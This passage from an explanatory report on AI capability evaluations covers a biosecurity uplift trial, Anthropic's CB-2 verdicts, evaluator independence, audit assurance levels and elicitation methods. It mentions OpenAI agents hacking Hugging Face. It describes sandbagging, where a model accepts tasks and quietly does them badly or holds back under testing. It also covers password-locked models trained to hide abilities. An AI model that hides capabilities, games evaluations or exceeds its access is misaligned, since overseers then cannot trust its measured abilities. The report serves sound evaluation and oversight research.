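Even so, the difference comes from very few people, since the percentages fit 4 successes out of 77 and 5 out of 76. By the usual approximation, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by nearly four fifths to AI almost tripling it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

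The result is still informative about expert judgement. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models had outperformed experts on benchmarks of planning and troubleshooting experiments. In the March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks. A fourfold gain in the laboratory lies outside the range above, so anyone who expected the full gain on those tasks to carry over to the laboratory would have been wrong, at least for the models and novices in this trial.

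An expert grader can therefore correctly judge that a model's plan is good but misjudge what a novice would achieve with it. The trial somewhat supports specialists who regard hands-on skill as the main obstacle, but it is much weaker evidence that AI does not help novices. So few people in either group finished that AI could have helped with individual steps without visibly changing the final result, and models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

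### Two verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise and judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

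The first verdict needs little evidence, because Anthropic treats the model as dangerous and adds safeguards without having to prove that novices would succeed with its help. The laboratory trial does not contradict this verdict, since it tested older models and could not rule out a useful effect even for them.

The second verdict is an inability claim, so it needs much more support. Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across the whole set of tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concludes that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

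Scores can support the first step of this argument by showing whether two models perform similarly, but they cannot show that either is below the threshold. No number of correct answers marks the point at which a model could replace a leading weapons scientist, so someone has to judge which weaknesses keep a model below that point. *CB Threat Models*, a set of public notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists the weaknesses behind the same verdict for that model, most of which take an expert to notice. The model over-engineered its designs, was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones, and struggled with work that needed genuinely new approaches.

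Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human-run tests of Mythos 5.1, and only three gave feedback on how much it could help with chemical weapons. Even if all three thought it fell short, up to 63% of equally qualified experts could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

Anthropic (2026) also reasons that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach CB-2 because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. This is sensible, because a weaker model should be below any threshold that a stronger one has not reached. The comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is less safe. The two are roughly equal, so the argument works only if Mythos 5.1 was some distance below the threshold. A series of models, each modestly better than the last, could cross the threshold without any single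 improvement looking important.

The scores also don't put models in a single order. Anthropic used only automated tests for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. On one part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Mythos 5.1, but it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. Overall, Anthropic judged it much less able than Mythos 5.1 to help with novel weapons. This is probably right, but Anthropic had to decide which results mattered.

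The verdict also depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic changed in May 2026 with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

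The change in wording affects how much the model's weaknesses matter. A team that already includes an expert can discard an over-engineered design and still benefit from the rest of the model's work, unlike a team that relies on the model in place of an expert. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2, and it called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. Finding significant uplift below CB-2 is compatible with the new wording but would be harder to reconcile with the old.

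Outside testing of Opus 5.5 does little to settle the matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and the firm Frontier Design among the external evaluators. But METR (2026) tested how far the model might speed up AI research, and says it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its involvement therefore doesn't support the CB-2 verdict.

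Nobody can check the CB-2 judgement with a laboratory trial like Hong's, because no responsible researcher would ask participants to build a novel weapon. The nearest substitute is a planning exercise, such as the one Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models* reports that no participant produced a plan that the expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. That is evidence of a real limit, but it comes from experts reading plans, and Hong's trial showed that success on paper can differ greatly from success in practice.

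## Evaluator independence

Outside specialists may still depend on a developer for their income, the evidence they see and even the test itself. In the backing argument for Larch, the independence claim was that nobody who ran or graded Cyber-20 stood to gain from a low score, which is only part of what a reader may want from an independent evaluator.

### Four kinds of independence

- *Independence of organisation* means that the evaluators do not answer to the people who decide on the release.
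- *Independence of money* means that their income does not depend on what they find.
- *Independence of information and access* means that they can get evidence the developer did not select for them.
- *Independence of method* means that their test would not fail for the same reasons as the developer's.

An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. A consultancy that hopes for another contract from the developer is a separate organisation but has a financial reason to please it. A charity with its own funds may see only the transcripts that the developer chose to send. A second team inside the developer is not organisationally or financially independent, but if it writes new exercises and builds its own harness, it may catch an error that an outside firm would repeat by rerunning Cyber-20.

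An evaluator that is organisationally and financially separate from the developer is less tempted to stop looking once the score is reassuring, and unrestricted access guards against selective evidence. None of these safeguards corrects an honest mistake in the test's design. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". If a developer hands over only the grading, it still chooses the tasks.

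### Why a second evaluator may add little

Weaver, McDermid and Kelly compare this problem to common cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards. They call two methods *conceptually* independent if they rest on different theories, as when one engineer runs a program and another analyses its code without running it. Methods are *mechanistically* independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, for example by testing the program on two kinds of machine.

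They rank the combinations in the order below. The examples show what a second laboratory might do after the first has run Cyber-20.

| Independence from the first test | What the second laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Conceptual and mechanistic | It has novices attack a practice network with and without Larch, using its own software. |
| Conceptual only | It runs the same trial with novices, but connects Larch to the network through the first team's harness. |
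| Mechanistic only | It gives Larch new capture-the-flag exercises in its own harness. |
| None | It reruns Cyber-20 in the first team's harness. |

The ranking generally holds, but it can fail. If the first team's harness drops Larch's commands, a trial with novices that uses the same harness will have the same fault, while new exercises in a new harness will not. But running more exercises cannot show whether exercises poorly represent real attacks. For safety-critical goals, Weaver and colleagues recommend at least two conceptually independent items of evidence.

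A plain rerun adds little evidence. In the earlier calculation, at s = 0.9, a capable model had a 13.5% chance of a low score, and unsound evaluations accounted for 9 of those percentage points. A second laboratory with no ties to the developer might use the same exercises and harness and also report 1 out of 20. Whatever made the first evaluation unsound would almost certainly affect the second too, so the 9 points remain. Even if the two results are otherwise independent, a capable model has about a 9.2% chance of scoring low both times. The ratio in favour of inability rises from 7.4 to 10.8, so a reader who started at even odds goes from 88% to 92% confidence that the model lacks the capability.

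If the two evaluations had shared nothing, the chance would have been 0.135 × 0.135, or 1.8%, the ratio would have been about 55, and the same reader would have been 98% confident. Even 10.8 overstates how much the rerun adds, because a capable model that fails these 20 exercises in one sound test will probably fail them in the next.

### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three purposes for third-party assessment. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's assessment by rerunning tests, reviewing methods or examining the reasoning from results to a safety claim. In *robustness* work, they apply methods they choose themselves. In *supplementation*, they add skills or staff to the developer's testing.

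Only robustness work offers much independence of method. Confirmation is still useful. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals errors in how the first team implemented a test, or shows that a model is surprisingly sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Supplementation hardly counts as an independent check, because a security firm that writes half of Cyber-20 may greatly improve the test but then has its own work to defend.

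The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold. That is risky when developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a flawed test can make the model look far from the threshold when it isn't. Developers should sometimes use a different method as well, even when the score seems to make a second test unnecessary.

The Forum describes its members' practices and does not prescribe standards. AEF-1 is a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a separate association of outside evaluators. It covers the minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation rather than its purpose. Evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and their freedom to publish both matter, since a developer could allow the first and still control what they publish.

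### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an outside audit can provide.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, mostly through an interface to several versions of the model | Standard tests found no dangerous capability, and the company's documents show no glaring problem. | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company conceals |
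| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and the means to remove all safeguards | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure. | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any major training run. | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
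| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with inspections of hardware and premises | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to evade them. | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and the best work reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples of AAL-1 work. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their trade secrets. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

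AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology and institutions that are not ready. At AAL-3, auditors must monitor training continuously and track the company's computing power closely enough to notice a hidden training run. They also need cryptographic evidence that the logs are genuine. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body and payment from someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 adds hardware that produces proof of what it has been running, and destructive tests of sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain and conditional on large investments.

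For Larch, an AAL-1 audit would leave the main doubt open, because a weak test misses capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation. An AAL-2 audit would help more, since its auditors reproduce some of the developer's tests, look for sandbagging and check that the tested model is the deployed one. Much of what the higher levels add protects against a company that lies, which helps less when an honest developer has a poor test. The levels are also only a proposal and don't show what audits have caught. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted the levels.

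### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's own arrangements vary. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may not make it dependent, but the joint business gives it a stake in Anthropic's success. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

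Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. That would avoid a conflict of interest, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the field and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. No single developer could then reward or punish an evaluator, although all evaluators would still depend on the industry for funding.

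Evaluators also depend on developers for future access, which would put pressure on them even if no money changed hands. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how the two nonprofits revised their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been lost. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and editing.

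The same investigation shows why the length of access matters. The researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

Developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and no common rules limit that choice. In June 2026, the European Union's AI Office was still asking experts what independence requirements external evaluators should meet, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

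The choice does the most damage when the developer also controls publication. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Suppose Larch's developer quietly hires three evaluators with independent methods and can block any of their reports. If Larch is capable and each evaluator has a 13.5% chance of missing this, the chance that at least one reports a low score is 35%. A reader who sees only that report should use a ratio of 2.8, not 7.4. If the developer had announced a single evaluator in advance, a veto would not weaken a favourable report in this way, though the absence of a report would be suspicious. Developers should therefore name every evaluator before testing starts.

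### The promise of embedded evaluators

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development. As a first step, he pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company and give them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

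Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six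 évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team works separately from other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Other evaluators working with Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Its review is probably the most relevant of these arrangements for supporting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but SecureBio has the weakest publication rights.

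OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it supplements their work more than it provides an independent check.

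According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors' access can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with the engineers responsible. But they have much less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

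*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's publication terms, which are mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable because it lets readers see where the developer narrowed the evidence.

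OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some employees may still hesitate to speak. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three staff members for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

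OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. They do not address whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a developer could not cite them to support a score like Larch's, even if all four assessors published favourable reports.

### The case for insiders

A developer's own team knows how it trained the model, which prompts get the best results and which tools the model handles well. The Frontier Model Forum stresses this knowledge and holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but not replace it. This is a serious objection to relying on outsiders for an inability argument. If Larch's developers could get it to solve 9 exercises and an outside team only 1, the independent result would be the less accurate one.

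One reply is that the people best able to raise the score work for a company that benefits from a low one. They may stop trying too early, without intending to deceive anyone. This is a reason to distrust a low score from insiders, but it doesn't show that outsiders would do better.

A stronger reply is that the developer can use both its own team and an outside one. The highest genuine score counts, whoever obtains it. The outside team can start from the developer's best set-up, add its own tools and exercises, and publish both sets of results. An outside team that is worse at elicitation does no harm as long as nobody treats its low score by itself as confirmation.

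Better access would also narrow the gap in knowledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model shortly before release cannot catch problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo is not neutral, since it had already taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but others have reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomes draft EU rules that could give evaluators access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever the developer's employees can see.

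Outside evaluators lack an insider's knowledge even when a company gives them generous access. METR and Redwood had so much material to review at OpenAI that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Von Arx notes that employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. An outside team testing Larch may therefore learn more by talking to the engineer who built the harness for an afternoon than by reading the logs for another month.

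## Elicitation effort

An afternoon with the engineer who built Larch's harness could be so useful because a score depends on both the model and its set-up. Elicitation is the work of finding a set-up in which the model shows its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it explains how the testers elicited those capabilities. A developer that uses a low score to argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability therefore has to show what its testers tried.

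### Prompting and repeated attempts

Prompting is the method that takes the least effort. Testers can explain the tools more clearly, add a worked example, or ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). Much of the gain comes from removing silly mistakes. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list some that AI agents make, such as submitting an answer without checking it, waiting for approval that nobody will give, or describing how to do the task instead of doing it. How much a better prompt raises the score depends on how bad the first prompt was.

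Repeated attempts can greatly increase a score. Suppose Larch has a 5% chance of solving each exercise in Cyber-20 on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt at each exercise, it should solve about 1 of the 20. With ten, it has a 40% chance of solving each exercise at least once and should solve about 8, well above the threshold of 5. A report of "1 out of 20" therefore means little without the number of attempts, and the developer has to set the threshold for the same number of attempts.

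Ten attempts help an attacker only if she can tell which one worked. A hacker can see whether she got in, although a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Someone with ten laboratory protocols may have no easy way to tell which one is right.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the effects of repeated submission and feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, they let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark, and feedback helped most on expert questions and on one of the two software benchmarks. Testers should give the model whatever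 feedback the attacker would have.

Developers have sometimes left out these basic steps. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the testers keep the best. It believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and it began to track such gaps. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published the same day, said more mildly that standard techniques might have elicited "slightly better" performance and that the models were still far enough from the thresholds. The claim about distance from the thresholds is partly circular, because the missing techniques might have raised the scores Anthropic used to measure it.

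The same review shows how deadlines can conflict with thorough elicitation. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six so that the teams would not have to rush.

### Tools and harness

The harness made a large difference to GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws, and to a far stronger model's score in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with different harnesses, both published on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. It is not a dangerous capability test, but the two scores show how much a harness can matter.

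ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its Standard harness for every developer's models. In this harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

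| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The cost of a run is a poor guide to how well ARC Prize elicited the model. In the Standard harness, the most expensive run scored 35.2% and the cheapest scored 62.7%.

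Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

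The Standard harness is the right choice for comparing models. A developer arguing that a model lacks an ability needs to use the higher score, because attackers will use whichever harness works best. Attackers can also use the provider's special features if those features are available to paying customers.

Tools also extend what a model can do. A third harness let Astra run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and then programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats results from that harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is the only performance that matters to an attacker.

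### Computing budget

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. If the cap is too low, a model can fail a task simply because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues raised the caps to between ten and a thousand times the usual levels, for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The models could also replace the earlier part of a long run with a summary to avoid running out of working memory. Higher caps substantially improved results in mathematics, command-line work, expert questions and cybersecurity, with smaller gains elsewhere.

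Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A developer that keeps last year's budget cap may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

How testers divide a budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting it among several short runs worked best on questions that the models answered without tools, and worst on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a computer that the model changes step by step. Cyber-20 takes place in such an environment, so its testers should probably favour long runs, although this comparison did not include the cyber data.

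The evaluation used simple methods on purpose. Its results are a lower bound on what the models can do, and a team that tailored its harness to one benchmark might get better results.

### Fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed, but it can also teach the model something new. When a score rises after fine-tuning, the testers may not know which happened. This matters less if attackers could fine-tune the model too, as anyone can once a developer publishes the weights. If attackers can only chat with the model, the higher score may overstate the danger.

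METR nevertheless counts some fine-tuning as part of the minimum effort. It wants testers to train the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. One reason is that it is hard to estimate the upper limit of what many users might achieve with clever prompting. Another is that a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

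Refusals need separate treatment. Suppose Larch refused 8 of the 19 exercises that it did not solve. The testers know only that it tried and failed the other 11, and its score without the refusals could be anywhere from 1 to 9. To narrow that range, they can test a version without safety training, or train the model to comply.

Compliance does not guarantee an honest effort, however. Taylor and colleagues warn that training aimed only at explicit refusals could produce a model that accepts every task and quietly does some of them badly. Testers can look for this by comparing the model's work on dangerous tasks with its work on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

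### How much effort is enough

In the template by Goemans and colleagues, elicitation effort is adequate if it matches what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably do. But the attacker's own skill is a poor measure of what she can get out of the AI model. A novice can download a harness that an expert has published, or copy a prompt that thousands of other users took months to find, while the testers may have had only a week.

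Her budget is a more useful limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at large budgets indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, while scores at small budgets indicate what people with fewer resources could do. Larch's developer is worried about novices, so it could use the score at a budget a novice could afford. It should also look at scores for somewhat larger budgets, since one she can't afford in May could be affordable a year later if prices fall.

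*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers on whether they justify that their elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. One framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, and stated that testing must avoid underestimating the model. It received 50% on this criterion because the developer had not connected those methods to any particular attacker.

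Testers can also add a safety margin for improvements they did not find. To estimate this margin, METR (2024) measured how much further work had improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The gains are only a very rough guide. METR notes that the tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents particularly well, which would exaggerate the gains, but that a team with better access to the model could probably have achieved more.

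### METR's procedure

In its guidelines, METR proposes that testers first work on a set of practice tasks and then run the real test. They read the failed runs and sort the causes:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
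- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that works on one task but may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

The testers must correct spurious failures even during the real test. They can repair the fault and run the task again, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. If 3 of Larch's 19 failures were refusals and the testers counted those runs as successes, its score would be 4, just below the threshold. Real failures still count as failures if the testers tried in good faith to fix such failures on the practice tasks.

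Under METR's stopping rule, the testers may stop practising once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important causes. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tries to prove them wrong.

The weak point is deciding which failures are real, because a developer that wants a low score has a reason to call a failure real when a better prompt would fix it. METR's guidelines include some protection against this. Outsiders can read the transcripts and check each label, and testers may not exclude or repeat runs to lower the total. Low scores on easy tasks are another warning sign, because a properly elicited model should do best on those. If Larch failed the easiest exercises in Cyber-20, a reviewer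 should suspect the set-up.

METR called its recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. METR labels the collection containing the recommendations version 0.1, and its page lists no later version. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, while the testers of Cyber-20 had five days.

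### What a record of effort should contain

A reviewer who was not in the room needs six things:

- *Hours.* How long did each person work, and on which part of the set-up?
- *Tokens.* What was the cap on each exercise, how many tokens did the model use, and how many failed runs hit the cap?
- *Attempts.* How many did the model get at each exercise, and did it learn whether it had succeeded?
- *Variants.* Which prompts, tools, harnesses and fine-tuned versions did the testers try, including those that did worse?
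- *The curve.* How did the score change as they increased the budget or improved the set-up?
- *The stopping rule.* When did they plan to stop, did they write this down beforehand, and did they keep to it?

The list of variants shows whether the testers tried many different ideas or kept retrying the same one. The stopping rule matters because a team can stop as soon as the score looks safe, without meaning to cheat. Stopping only after five different changes in a row have failed to raise the score gives readers a reason to believe that the easy gains are gone, but stopping on a fixed date does not.

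### Curves and hours

The number of hours spent on elicitation is the easiest item to report but the least informative, since a team can spend all of them on a harness that drops the model's commands. A curve showing how the model's score changed with effort is better evidence.

Suppose two teams each spend 200 hours on a model and report that it solved 3 of the 20 exercises. Both also record its score at smaller token budgets.

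| Tokens per exercise | First team's score | Second team's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 0 |
| 3 million | 3 | 1 |
| 10 million | 3 | 2 |
| 30 million | 3 | 3 |

The first team has some evidence that more tokens would not help, while the second knows only what the model scored when its budget ran out. If the pattern continued, the model would reach the threshold of 5 at roughly 300 million tokens, and the developer would have to ask whether the attacker could afford that many tokens. With so few exercises, a difference of one could be due to chance, so both teams should average several runs.

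The second team's curve would look flat on a graph with a linear token axis, because the last point gained took 20 million extra tokens and the first took only 2 million. Testers should plot the score against token budgets that grow by a constant factor, as in the table.

Evaluators can draw much of the curve of success against budget from runs they already have, by checking whether the model had succeeded by the time a long run reached each smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents in computer security, rates claims about budgets as most credible when they rest on cutting the same run short in this way. The method may slightly understate success at small budgets, since a model told it had less might have worked faster.

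The study also shows why evaluators have to measure the curve on the model they are testing. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, success rose with spending. On the other benchmark, BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens the DeepSeek models used. One model's heavy token use therefore does not show that another model got too few.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that the success rate on Cybench rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens. A much larger token budget hardly improved the results of one unnamed model, even though it had hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed runs. The model was probably stuck, but without the curve of success rate against tokens, a reviewer would have wrongly concluded from the 81% that it needed a larger budget.

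Even so, McFadyen and colleagues found gains in cybersecurity at budgets far above 150,000 tokens, with other models and a different set-up. A flat curve applies only to the set-up that produced it, and it can mislead in several ways:

- Something other than the budget may be holding the score down. McFadyen and colleagues mention time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long conversations.
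- The whole harness may be wrong for the model. In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose by 16 points from medium to high effort, by 4.5 at the next step and by 3.4 at the last. A reader might have guessed that it would level off in the sixties. The other harness took it to 99.9%.
- The scoring may be too coarse. If Larch gets further into each exercise with every increase in budget but never reaches the flag, its score stays at 1. One cyber test used by McFadyen and colleagues avoids this by counting progress through 32 steps.
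- The model may be holding back, in which case more tokens only give it more room to do so.

Several curves of score against elicitation effort are better than one. If the score stays flat as testers raise the budget, then change the harness, and then fine-tune the model, a single hidden fault is less likely to be the cause.

### Experiments on models with hidden abilities

Testers normally cannot know how much ability they have missed, so researchers study the problem by hiding an ability on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure the full ability, then test how much of it an elicitation method recovers without the password. The 2025 auditing game by Taylor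 and colleagues used the same technique.

| Method | Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024 | Taylor and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Not the focus of the experiments | Did not reliably recover the ability |
| Training on good solutions to the same kind of task | One solution often recovered most of the ability when answers were long | One solution recovered all of it |
| Training on solutions to other tasks | Often recovered the ability | Failed |
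| Training on poor solutions | Recovered part of it, however many solutions there were | – |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers | Recovered most of it if the model had fairly good examples to start from | – |
| Training against refusals | – | Failed |

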